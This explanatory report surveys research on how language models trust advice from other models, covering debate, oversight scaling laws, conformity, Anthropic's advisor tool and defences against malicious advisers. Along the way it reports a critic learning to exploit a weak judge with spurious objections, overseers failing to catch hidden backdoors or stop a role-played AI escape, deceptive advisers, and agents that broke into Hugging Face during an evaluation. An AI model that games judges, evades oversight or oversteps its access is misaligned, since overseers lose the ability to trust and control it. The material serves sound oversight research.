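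### Advisers who argue for the wrong side

In that study the proposer gave what it judged to be the right answer, so the judges faced honest mistakes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing deception. Its consultant had to argue either that a claim about COVID-19 was true or that it was false, and the assigned side was wrong half the time. In the debates, one model argued for each side.

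The small judge Qwen-2.5-7B was right 70.7% of the time after a debate and about 52% after consultancy, close to what a judge would score by believing every consultant. In further tests, which also covered claims about the climate, strong and weak consultants swayed it equally. The larger judge, GPT-4o, did better with a strong consultant than with a weak one.

Strong and weak consultants swayed the judge equally, which shows that it couldn't tell from the arguments alone how able its adviser was. Trusting both equally wasn't a mistake in this experiment, because strong consultants were wrong as often as weak ones, but it would be in ordinary use, where the stronger source is usually right more often. Goldman hoped that a novice could infer expertise from how someone argues, but this small model failed to do so, as did much larger models that were impressed by impossible statistics.

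Human judges were vulnerable too, giving up a correct answer about half the time when a consultant argued against it. Judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates. Hearing the other side seems to protect judges mainly by helping them keep correct answers they already had.

Both of these judge models are old, but newer ones don't benefit reliably from debate either. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for what judges believed beforehand, so that a judge who already knew the answer wouldn't count as a success for debate. In one set-up, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance.

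A source trained on rewards from a weak judge might learn to fool that judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that when training took the form of a debate, judges stayed accurate and the debaters' own answers improved without later getting worse. But it also describes another 2026 study, on mathematics, in which the answers improved while the critic learned to exploit the weaker judge with spurious objections. A receiver that checks objections would be harder to exploit this way.

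### What happens as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how much stronger the source can be than the receiver before checking stops working. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a gap of 400 points means the stronger player should score about ten times as often as the weaker one. They took each model's general ability from its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, and gave each model separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight in four games.

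From the trends they estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a model 400 points above it in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Vote out the one hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

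All four figures fall as the gap widens. Debate has by far the highest success rate, 51.7%, which Elasky and his co-authors cite in its favor. But Engels and colleagues point out that a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, so the judge contributes almost nothing at this gap.

The trends behind these numbers are more encouraging for debate. Better judges did better, and better debaters were no harder to judge, presumably because a stronger liar also faced a stronger opponent. In Backdoor Code, the attacker gained more from general ability, but only because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

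The estimates already assume the best use of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of five steps that each work 90% of the time works only 59% of the time. More steps help when the game favours the overseer, but a single step is best when it favours the model being overseen.

These figures are extrapolations from simple games in which older models deceived because a prompt told them to, so the order of the games matters more than the exact values. In the later study of critics, Elasky and his co-authors replaced the judge Qwen3.5-35B with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, which raised the judge's score in consultancy from 0.69 to 0.81. With a critic, the same change raised the score only from 0.83 to 0.84. One good critique made up for nearly all of the smaller judge's disadvantage for these two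 judges, but for none of it when the judge was Qwen3-4B. The size of the gap may therefore matter less than whether the receiver is still strong enough to check what the critic points out.

### Claims with no cheap check

When a check would take too many resources to run on every claim, the receiver can check claims at random, provided that the source can't predict which ones it will pick. If the receiver checks one claim in ten and the source tells twenty lies, the chance that it checks none of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Random checks deter lying only if the source loses something when it is caught, such as its place on the developer's list of approved models.

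The receiver lacks the means to check some other claims. In the simplest case, given by Irving and his co-authors, two debaters can't usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. Likewise, the receiver can't check a source's report of what a customer said in an unrecorded phone call. A critic can say that such a claim sounds unlikely, but the critic's opinion is more testimony. The experiments on critics covered only code and logic puzzles, where a good objection gives the judge something to test. The researchers who ran them say it is untested whether a critique would help as much with a research plan or a business decision.

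Many messages mix claims that the receiver can check with claims that it can't. Suppose the larger coding model advises the smaller one to replace a library, because the library crashes on dates after 2037 and because its maintainers have privately said that they won't fix it. The smaller model can confirm the first reason by running the library with a date in 2038, but this test doesn't make the second reason any more likely. If the smaller model gives the second reason a 70% chance of being true, its confidence that both hold can't exceed 70%, however thoroughly it tests the library. A source with its own reasons for replacing the library would put the lie in the claim about the maintainers, because the smaller model can't check it.

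## How do language models treat each other's claims today?

When a receiver can't check a claim, such as the private remark by the library's maintainers, its response depends on habits it learned in training. Researchers study these habits by putting models in groups, or by showing a model scripted messages from supposed experts and colleagues, and recording when it changes its answer. Some experiments test whether models follow stronger models, and others test whether they follow impressive labels. Neither habit helps a receiver much unless the receiver is also more likely to change its answer when the new answer is true.

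### A consensus about nothing

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, mixed strong and weak models in one population to see whose view would spread. In one version, the population has eight copies each of Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each agent's memory holds the last twenty labels it has heard, and the labels are meaningless strings such as "fmhja". At the start, every Opus agent's memory contains one label, every Sonnet agent's another, and every Haiku agent's a third. At each step, the experimenters pick two agents at random. One outputs a label, and the other adds it to its memory and drops the oldest entry. After enough steps, the population almost always uses a single label.

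In all seven model families tested, the strongest model's label won most often and the weakest model's least often. Each label would win a third of the runs if the models had equal influence, but in Google's Gemma 4 family, the largest model's label won 78% of 108 runs. When only Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 played, Opus's label won 39 of 48 runs.

The labels have no meaning and none is correct, so the stronger models had no extra knowledge for the weaker ones to defer to. The prompt contained no instruction to agree and no information about which model had produced a label. A Haiku agent that ended up using Opus's label therefore had no way to recognise Opus as a better source.

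The explanation seems to be that stronger models are more consistent. Suppose a memory contains two labels, and one of them fills a share *m* of it. Minegishi and colleagues model the chance that the agent outputs this label as

*m* + *w* · *m*(1 − *m*)(2*m* − 1),

where *w* measures how much the agent exaggerates the majority in its memory. If *w* is 0, the agent outputs each label as often as it has heard it. With a memory that is 60% one label, the largest Qwen 3.5 model (*w* = 2.91) would output that label 74% of the time and the smallest (*w* = 0.22) only 61%. The large model therefore keeps repeating its original label while others trickle into its memory, and the small model soon starts passing on whatever it hears. Minegishi and colleagues conjecture that larger models are simply better at picking up patterns from their context. They estimated *w* from the same runs that it is supposed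 to explain, so the fit shows that the account is consistent and doesn't test it independently.

This matters for a team of models that settles on its strongest member's answer. The other models' agreement may add no more evidence than the follower's agreement with his guru in Goldman's example, since models in the naming game came to agree with the strongest model even though there was no correct answer. Models have more evidence to use when a question does have a correct answer. Minegishi and colleagues cite one study in which agents with the correct answer had the most influence, and another in which mixed teams beat their strongest member when good reasoning was easy to recognise. When good reasoning was hard to recognise, plausible but wrong reasoning displaced it.

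A stronger model does not always have more influence. Rahman and colleagues found that strong and weak consultants swayed a small judge equally. These consultants wrote whole arguments, not single labels.

### One false note

A judge that can inspect the evidence itself should be hard to mislead. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had four language models judge whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as moving records into a database or fixing a bug. Each judge saw everything the agent had done and could investigate the result with tools, for example by running code or querying the database. Automatic checks determined the correct verdict.

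Each judge assessed each piece of work three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with one sentence added to the judge's instructions, telling it that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The researchers made up the expert and gave no evidence for the opposite verdict.

A model makes a *harmful flip* when it changes a correct answer to a wrong one after hearing a source. The note caused harmful flips in up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, averaged over five sets of tasks. The rate was highest for an Opus model, which had been the most accurate judge.

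| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Accuracy if a false note accompanies every correct verdict | Accuracy if a note contradicts every verdict, right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Opus model | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

The four judges had similar ability but differed greatly in how readily they gave way. Sonnet may have done well partly because models tend to favor their own output, and it had produced the work in two of the five sets. In the larger of those two sets, it gave up only 3% of its correct verdicts.

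To find out why judges flipped, Brown and colleagues had a panel of three language models compare each flipped run with the same judge's run without the note. In 67% of Sonnet's harmful flips and 75% of the Opus model's, the judge had investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred anyway. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had arrived in the database and still failed the work, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." Kawada and Kellis's models similarly used solutions they had rejected.

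The other flips came from invented evidence or from giving up too soon. One judge found all nine files in the right folders, then concluded, without evidence, that the real check would look somewhere else. Another judge, told that an analysis of a company's employees was complete, stopped after finding a table with 12 rows. Without that note, it had gone on to open the real table, which listed 300,024 people. The two open-weight judges made more of these mistakes.

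The percentages are approximate, because they include some graded ratings with no verified right answer and because an Opus model had the deciding vote when the panel split three ways. But the database example doesn't depend on the panel's interpretation, since the judge stated both the right conclusion and its reason for abandoning it.

Longer investigations were associated with slightly more harmful flips for the two Claude judges and slightly fewer for the open-weight judges. This is a correlation, and difficult cases may both take longer and leave a judge easier to sway, so it doesn't show whether asking a judge to look harder would help.

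### What gives a note its weight

Brown and colleagues also varied the wording, using Sonnet as the judge. They showed it failed work and a list of possible error types, then measured how many of the types it had left unmarked it would mark as present after reading a note. Sonnet marked 80% of them when the note said a domain expert had found them, 62% when it named no source, 54% when it named an automated checker and 38% when it named another language model acting as a judge. The note attributed to another model therefore had the least influence, though still a lot for a claim without evidence.

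Confidence also mattered. When the source was the automated checker, "definitely" produced a shift of 62% and "possibly" a shift of 22%. In a separate comparison, Sonnet shifted two to three times as much when it was told the errors were there as when it was asked to check for them. A developer could presumably use this by passing on a source's claims as things to check, at least when the receiver can check them.

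Warning the judge about such notes reduces both the errors they cause and the errors they correct. When the instructions told Sonnet that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion, the share of its correct verdicts that the notes overturned fell from 18% to 5%, and the share of its wrong verdicts that they corrected fell from 30% to 12%. Across all four judges, about a third of the corrections came from better investigation. In one, a note prompted the judge to look up an archived copy of a blocked web page, which showed that the agent's claim was false.

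Whether the warning helps depends on how reliable the notes are. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time without notes, and the notes are equally reliable whether the judge is right or wrong. On Sonnet's figures, the warning then raises accuracy if the notes are right less than about 68% of the time and lowers it if they are right more often. A source much stronger than the receiver will often exceed 68%, so a blanket warning could do more harm than good.

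In this experiment, the label was not attached to a real source. In the naming game, the sources differed in ability but had no labels. None of the studies discussed here varies ability and label separately, by having strong and weak models each speak under both true and false descriptions. Unless a weaker model is also tested under the same label, researchers can't tell whether a model follows a strong adviser because its advice is good or because the prompt calls it an expert.

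### Is it easier to mislead a model than to correct it?

If a model's trust tracked the truth, it would give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested this in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, using four older models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, saw six simulated peers' answers without any reasons, and then answered again.

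The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers disagreed among themselves, and 62.9% when all six peers gave the same wrong answer. They corrected 32.7% of their initially wrong answers when the peers disagreed, and 51.5% when all six were right. Unanimity therefore raised the rate of abandoning correct answers by 47 percentage points, but raised the rate of correcting wrong ones by only 19.

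These numbers make the asymmetry look larger than it is. In the condition with disagreement, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer had the most votes. That kept harmful changes low and helpful ones high in that condition. Qwen2.5-7B followed a unanimous group to a wrong answer 95.5% of the time and to a right one 98.2% of the time, so it was no easier to mislead than to correct. Yet compared with the condition with disagreement, unanimity raised its rate of harmful changes by 91 points and its rate of helpful ones by 43. Qu and colleagues also note that the questions a model first got wrong are probably harder.

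A fairer comparison uses only those harder questions. The models switched to their peers' unanimous answer 51.5% of the time when it was right and 56.8% of the time when it was a different wrong answer. This is more worrying than the headline result because it suggests that the models could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. How often a model like this ends up right depends almost entirely on how often its sources are right.

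Titles such as "team leader" and "research director" didn't help the models tell right answers from wrong ones either. As the number of peers with titles increased from one to five, the rate of switching to their answer rose by about 30 percentage points when that answer was right and 28 points when it was wrong. However, all the peers without titles gave the opposite answer, so each extra title also meant an extra vote for the titled peers' answer. Giving a title to a single peer in the disagreeing group modestly raised harmful changes, from 15.6% to 20.6%.

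### Stubborn and suggestible

The same model can look stubborn or gullible depending on whether it is shown its earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then told it about another language model, which they had invented, and stated that model's accuracy. They said this model had chosen the same answer or the other one, or they withheld its choice.

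Overall, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its earlier answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the figures were 85.0% and 39.2%. Gemma wasn't just copying the answer it saw, since when the researchers replaced its answer with a wrong one on an easy task about even numbers, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time.

Gemma also gave contrary advice too much weight. When its earlier answer was hidden, contrary advice lowered its confidence by about 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice had close to the right effect. Suppose a receiver is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees. Under Bayes' rule, the receiver's confidence should drop to 63%, so it should keep its answer. A drop 2.6 times as large would leave the receiver about 37% confident, and it would switch.

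If a question has two possible answers, the opinion of an adviser that is right half the time should have no influence. Yet when an adviser described as 50% accurate disagreed with Gemma, and Gemma couldn't see its own earlier answer, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 77%. Gemma did take some account of the stated accuracy, as it should, and this threshold rose to 92% for advisers described as 60% accurate and 96% for those described as 70% accurate.

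Kumaran and colleagues found the same two tendencies in GPT-4o. Both models are old now, but the result suggests that developers should be careful about how they lay out a prompt. A small model that sees its own draft next to a larger model's advice may change its answer far less often than one whose draft is hidden, regardless of how good the advice is. If the small model records its own answer beforehand, that record should perhaps be left out of the text it reads when deciding.

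### Following when unsure

Some of this behaviour is reasonable. The same evidence should sway a receiver with no firm view more than one with good reason to be confident, and models do seem to behave this way. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models the same questions on medicine, economics and business 50 or 100 times each. They treated a model as certain if it always gave the same answer and as uncertain if its answers varied. A simulated user then suggested a new, wrong answer.

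On average, models switched to the wrong answer on 10 to 29% of the questions they were certain about, depending on the subject, and on 30 to 40% of those they were uncertain about. The difference ranged from 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points, but it was much larger for some models. Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7% of the economics questions it was certain about and on 77% of the others. Models also switched more often when the wrong answer was plausible.

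This fits the earlier finding about puzzles that models could and couldn't solve. The clearest signs of too much trust are the cases in which a model was certain of its answer but switched anyway. Even in those cases, a model that gave the same answer every time may not have had good grounds for it.

In addition to the effect of uncertainty, models generally gave way more often when the suggestion was attributed to "the attending physician" or a panel of senior economists. In some models this raised the rate mainly on questions they were certain about, and in GPT-5.4 mainly on questions they were uncertain about. All of this pressure came from a user, and training encourages models to please users in particular, so the rates could be lower when the objection comes from another model.

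### Going along without believing

A model that repeats a claim may not believe it. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026), twenty agents discussed a proposed rule, such as phasing out petrol leaf blowers in a neighbourhood. The prompt gave sixteen of them private reasons to oppose it. Support for the rule ranged across five levels of authority, from a casual remark by a few peers to an order from the top.

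Authority made almost no difference. At every level of authority, between 80 and 88% of private opponents failed to object in public. There was no trend, and the figure was highest for the casual remark. A statistical test on all the runs combined found a difference between levels, but six of the eight models showed none individually.

The two experiments measured different things, so this result need not conflict with the large effect of an expert's name on Sonnet. Sonnet had to decide whether some work was correct, and an expert's verdict would be evidence about that. The agents in the discussion had to decide whether to speak up, and their prompts told them they wanted to fit in. When YS removed that instruction and the hint that everyone else supported the rule, between 52 and 92% still conformed, depending on the model. So conformity didn't depend on being told to conform, but it still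 measures what agents are willing to say.

The agents who listened may still have been misled. After the discussion, YS privately asked opponents what share of the group was against the rule. The true figure was 80%, but the average estimate was 42% among agents running on Kimi-K2.7, 49% among those on GPT-4o and 66% among those on GPT-4o-mini. They apparently gave some credence to one another's insincere statements, although the prompt may also have influenced them. A receiver that asks several models for their opinions in a shared conversation could end up relying on a view that few of them would give in private.

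### Whose side the source is on

Models also treat a claim differently depending on whether it comes from their own group. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed twelve open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when there were no groups, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another.

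The model followed its own group more often even when the groups were arbitrary. When the prompt assigned it to "Group Blue", it followed a wrong Blue majority 16.4% of the time and a wrong Green majority 4.2% of the time. When the groups were model families, the figures were 16.4% for the model's own family and 6.9% for peers labelled as GPT models, though the increase for its own family could be due to chance.

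This weighs evidence backwards, because models from the same family share more of their mistakes. The low figures for outsiders don't show good judgment either. All the majorities in the experiment were wrong, and a model that discounts outsiders because of a colour would probably also discount them when they were right.

When Soffer and colleagues added one outsider who gave the right answer, the models followed their own group's wrong majority more often, 21.4% of the time instead of 16.7%. Adding an ally from the model's own group made almost no difference. In Solomon Asch's classic experiment on people, by contrast, a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%.

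Group pressure has also appeared outside such tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The agents had coordinated with one another, and Soffer and colleagues cite an investigation that found strong pressure among them to conform to the group's norms. These agents were peers, so the incident is evidence of how models influence their equals, not of deference to a stronger model.

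Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the difference between groups. Conformity without groups fell to 6.7%, and the rates for the model's own group (8.1%) and the other group (5.6%) were no longer clearly different from that. But developers often use a small model as the receiver to save money, and they may have it answer without reasoning first for the same reason.

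## What rules of deference can be built into a system?

A developer who doesn't want to rely on a model's tendencies can give it a rule for deference, either in its instructions or in the software that carries messages between models. Anthropic's advisor tool, available since April 2026, is one such arrangement. It pairs a cheaper model, the *executor*, which does the work, with a stronger *advisor* that the executor can consult. The executor is the receiver of testimony and the advisor is the source.

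### How the advisor tool works

Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the documentation for developers, describes a consultation as follows:

1. The executor decides that it wants help and calls the advisor. The call itself carries no question, though the executor can write one in its text beforehand.
2. Anthropic's server sends the advisor the whole conversation, including the developer's instructions, the results of every tool the executor has used, and whatever it has written so far.
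3. The advisor, which has no tools of its own, writes its advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens. The server discards the advisor's reasoning and passes on only the advice.
4. The executor carries on with the advice in its context.

This design removes some of the executor's usual reasons for doubt. The message comes through Anthropic's server, so the executor knows where it came from, and the server rejects any pair in which the advisor is less capable than the executor. The advisor has also seen all the executor's evidence, which meets one of Grundmann's conditions for letting an expert's judgment replace one's own. But the advisor can't run or look up anything, so if a step it recommends fails, the executor has learned something the advisor didn't know.

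The design also has drawbacks. The advisor always sees the executor's draft, so the executor can't ask for an opinion without revealing its own. An insincere advisor could see which tools the executor has, and so work out which lies the executor could catch.

When the newest Opus model is the advisor, the developer's software receives the advice only in encrypted form, although the executor can read it. The developer can still measure how many tasks succeed, but can't record which of the advisor's claims turned out to be true. A developer who wants that record can choose the older Opus 4.8, which returns its advice in plain text.

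### Who gains from advice

At launch, an Opus advisor more than doubled Haiku's score on the BrowseComp search test. The test has 1,266 problems, so chance can't explain a gain that large. Haiku with an advisor still scored 29% lower than the mid-sized Sonnet alone, but cost 85% less per task. Sonnet gained less from the same advisor. Its score on a set of programming problems in nine languages rose by 2.7 percentage points, and its cost per task fell by 11.9%.

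Anthropic now tells developers that the benefit shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's. The launch figures are consistent with this but don't prove it, since the two gains come from different tests, and Sonnet reasoned before answering only when it worked alone. Arithmetic gives a better reason to expect the benefit to shrink. In the earlier yes-or-no example, a receiver that was right 60% of the time gained 30 points by always deferring to a source that was right 90% of the time. A receiver that is right 85% of the time would gain only 5 points, because the source would correct it on 13.5% of questions and mislead it on 8.5%.

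Small models are poor at choosing when to consult a stronger one. Haiku 4.5 often didn't call the advisor on coding tasks, and a reminder early in the task raised its success rate by about 7 points. The same reminder had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly lowered Opus's success rate. Anthropic also tried a stricter rule that required Haiku to consult the advisor before the first change to any file, even a one-line change. A close variant raised Haiku's success rate on coding by about 7.5 points but lowered its accuracy on a web research test by about 4. So developers may do well to require small models to consult the advisor, but only for the kinds of work where consulting has been shown to help.

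Consulting the advisor too early can also hurt performance. Where executors normally waited until at least their seventh turn to consult it, a reminder at the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. This makes sense for an advisor without tools, which has only the information the executor has found by then.

### When the advice and the evidence conflict

For coding tasks, Anthropic suggests telling the executor to "give the advice serious weight." The executor should depart from the advice if a recommended step fails in practice, or if a primary source, such as the file in question, contradicts a specific claim. If the executor's findings support one approach and the advisor recommends another, the executor should call the advisor once more, describe the conflict, and ask what should decide between them, instead of silently switching.

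Under this arrangement, the executor trusts the advisor by default, subject to a short list of defeaters, and needs no evidence of its own about the advisor. Anthropic has the evidence that a reductionist would ask for, because it ranked the models and tested the pairs.

Most of this is sensible as a norm. The exceptions cover the evidence that a weaker model is best placed to have, since reading a file takes much less ability than planning a program. The warning against quiet switching addresses a real failure, because the judges who deferred to an imaginary expert had often reached the right conclusion first. Anthropic says Claude already behaves this way in its coding product, Claude Code, generally following the advisor but reporting a conflict when a file contradicts the advice. Because those judges gave way so readily, a developer should test whether the particular executor behaves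 this way too.

One sentence in the suggested instructions is too strong. According to it, a pass on the executor's own test is no evidence against the advice, only evidence that the test doesn't check what the advisor had in mind. Suppose the advisor warns of a bug, and the executor's test would pass 99% of the time without the bug and 90% of the time with it. Passing then multiplies the odds against the bug by only 1.1, so the sentence is nearly right. But if the executor wrote the test to catch that bug, and the test would pass only 5% of the time with it, passing multiplies the odds by about 20. The sentence is a reasonable precaution with a weak executor, whose tests tend to repeat its own misunderstandings, but it would make a better one ignore good evidence.

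The extra call can correct an honest advisor that overlooked something in a long conversation. It does little against an advisor with another aim, which would probably repeat its advice, and the rule lets that advisor decide. For high-stakes decisions, a developer could send the disagreement to a different model, preferably one that makes different mistakes.

### An advisor that wants the receiver to fail

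Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested what happens when the advice may be malicious. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, three kinds of task:

- finding a safe download of a video game among real websites, some of which carried scams or viruses;
- picking the best of four listings for the same item, one of them a real scam;
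- choosing which of four proposed code changes would fix a security flaw.

Another model, GPT-5, sent a suggestion with every move. The researchers gave GPT-5 the right answer and told it either to help or to mislead. In one shopping task, the helpful advisor warned that a 1969 convertible was suspiciously cheap, and the malicious one praised it as a bargain. The experiment tests trust in a source that knows the answer but may not be sincere, a problem that ability can't solve. It doesn't test trust in a more capable model, because GPT-5 is older than the models it advised.

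Bad advice cut the average success rate from 71.2% to 30.6%, and good advice raised it to 91.1%. Models with higher unaided scores didn't do reliably better under bad advice. Opus 4.8 fell from 70% to 60% on the code tasks and from 75% to zero on the website tasks, though there were only four website tasks.

The models could often tell that the advice was bad. When the researchers asked them to rate the advised action from −1 (directly against the goal) to 1 (achieves it), they gave malicious advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice an average of 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models were able to evaluate what they were told but trusted it naively. The models did have difficulty in some cases, though. Opus 4.8 rated bad suggestions at only −0.17, and on the website tasks the models rated good suggestions at just 0.05.

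### The vigilance harness

If a model can evaluate a suggestion but doesn't act on the evaluation, software can make the evaluation count. Robinson and colleagues built a *vigilance harness*, a program that puts three questions to the model in separate contexts:

- Which action does the advice recommend?
- How good is that action, from −1 to 1? The model answers this without seeing the advice.
- What would it do by itself? The model answers this without seeing the advice or the rating.

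Asking the questions separately prevents persuasive wording from affecting the rating or the model's own choice. The harness then combines the answers using two numbers. The first, *τ*, is the model's estimated success rate on such tasks without help. The second, *λ*, is the harness's running estimate, between 0 and 1, of how far the advisor is on the model's side. It starts at 0.5.

Each rating *v* changes *λ*. The harness takes (1 + *v*)/2 as the chance of seeing such advice from a helpful advisor and (1 − *v*)/2 as the chance of seeing it from a malicious one. Bayes' rule then gives a new probability that the advisor is helpful,

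*b* = *λ*(1 + *v*) / [*λ*(1 + *v*) + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *v*)],

and the harness moves part of the way towards it:

new *λ* = *λ* + 0.5 · |*v*| · (*b* − *λ*).

Suppose the larger coding model recommends deleting a configuration file, and the smaller one rates the deletion −0.6. Then *b* is 0.2, and *λ* falls from 0.5 to 0.41. A second suggestion with the same rating would lower *λ* to about 0.33.

Finally, the harness gives *τ* points to the model's own choice and *λ* points to the advised one, and takes the action with more points. When the two choices differ, the model follows the advice only if *λ* is greater than *τ*. A model that succeeds 70% of the time on its own would keep the configuration file.

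| Average success rate | Bad advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Advisor, no safeguard | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Advisor, with a warning in the prompt | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Advisor, with the harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |

The harness raised success by 36.4 points when the advice was bad, twice as much as a prompt warning that the advice might be manipulative did. But it lowered success by 17.2 points when the advice was good, and it used more tokens than the warning.

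In the table, however, models using the harness did about as well as they would have done with no advisor, whether the advice was good or bad. Based on these averages, the harness does better than both following advice freely and ignoring the advisor only when between about 32% and 39% of advisors are malicious, and even then its lead is less than half a point. Below that range, following advice freely works best, and above it, ignoring the advisor does.

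The formula explains why. After a single message, *λ* is 0.5 + *v*²/4 for a positive rating and 0.5 − *v*²/4 for a negative one, so it lies between 0.25 and 0.75. A model with *τ* = 0.7 will follow a first suggestion that conflicts with its own choice only if it rates the suggestion above 0.89. The shopping and code tasks ended after one choice, so a good advisor had no time to earn more trust. In a longer exchange, three suggestions rated 0.6 would raise *λ* to about 0.73, enough for the model to follow the advisor over its own choice. One suggestion rated −0.6 would then lower *λ* to 0.64, so the model would reject a visibly bad suggestion even from an advisor with a good record.

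The same arithmetic makes a weak receiver slow to reject advice. A model that succeeds only 30% of the time alone would reject a first suggestion only if it rated it below −0.89, and the malicious suggestions in the experiment averaged −0.47. When Robinson and colleagues set *τ* to 0.2, below the lowest value *λ* can reach after one message, the models always followed the advice in the shopping and code tasks, with 0% success under bad advice and 100% under good. Part of the problem is that the harness moves *λ* only part of the way to *b*. With a rating of −0.6, the full Bayesian step would lower *λ* to 0.2, and the weak receiver would refuse. A developer protecting a small model should probably use larger steps than the experiment did.

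Robinson and colleagues recommend setting *τ* to the model's measured success rate, which gave the best balance over all three tasks. On the shopping and code tasks, however, a *τ* of 0.5 would have done better if half the advisors were malicious. With that setting, the model takes any first suggestion it rates above zero. It then succeeds about 57% of the time instead of 65% under bad advice, but 97% instead of 78% under good advice.

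Larger steps don't help if the ratings are wrong. Robinson and colleagues also tried Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where a harmless-looking push can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves later. The models were worse at recognising bad moves there, and the simple warning worked better against bad advice than the harness did.

In philosophical terms, the harness is a form of local reductionism, because the receiver uses its own evidence to assess this speaker on this occasion. Like other forms of local reductionism, it works poorly when the source is much stronger than the receiver. A brilliant suggestion whose merit the receiver can't see gets the same low rating as a harmful one. That rating also lowers *λ*, so a source that is right about something surprising can lose influence as a result. The harness also doesn't separate goodwill from accuracy, because a helpful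 advisor in the experiment was always correct. To handle a well-meaning advisor that is often wrong, it would need another number for the advisor's reliability, which a developer could measure.

### Answering before reading the other answer

Developers can also use one step of the harness by itself, having the receiver work out its own answer before it sees the source's. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, studied a strict version in which a judge solves the problem, commits to its answer, and then accepts another model's answer only if the two match. Gozel cites an experiment by Zhou in which judges that reasoned step by step with a wrong answer in view accepted it 71.9% of the time, while judges that committed to an answer first accepted wrong ones 1.2% of the time.

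Few developers seem to have the judge commit first. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated judges, looked at the ready-made judge set-ups in eight popular software packages. None of the 24 relevant ones did this, and nine used the step-by-step version that Zhou had found ineffective.

Gozel then had Claude Sonnet 5 write small Python programs, which Claude Opus 4.8 judged. In each of twelve rounds, Sonnet wrote eight programs, and the two highest-scoring programs became the starting point for the next round. Half of a program's score came from tests and half from the judge. Hidden tests, which didn't count toward the score, showed which programs worked.

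One task was to merge overlapping intervals of numbers. In two runs, the judge gave high scores to 90 and 93 of the 96 programs, although those programs failed the hidden tests. The usual bug joined intervals that don't touch, such as 1 to 2 and 3 to 4. The judge found the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. When the judge had to commit to its own solution first, it gave no faulty program a high score in either run.

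On a task about reading durations, having the judge commit to its own solution first made things worse. The number of faulty programs with high scores rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's solution accepted badly formed durations, so programs with the same fault matched it. In one run, the final programs had nearly perfect scores but passed only two thirds of the hidden tests, exactly the same share as the judge's solution.

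So the method protects a judge only on problems it can solve. Gozel suggests checking this in advance by having the judge attempt each task a few times and running its answers through the hidden tests. This check cost between 3 and 15 pence per judge. Neither judge tested this way could solve the duration task. On the interval task, Opus 4.8 succeeded in one attempt out of three and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in all three. Haiku was also much harder to fool on that task. Without committing first, it gave high scores to only 4 faulty programs in a run of 96.

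The probe needs more than three attempts. Opus solved the interval task only once in three tries, yet committing first worked in both runs, so Opus may have been lucky with the solution it committed to. The experiment covered four small tasks, two of which Sonnet solved from the start. Haiku was the only judge weaker than the model it judged, and Gozel ran it once in each condition. Haiku's success is encouraging because it shows that the weaker model can be the better judge of a particular problem.

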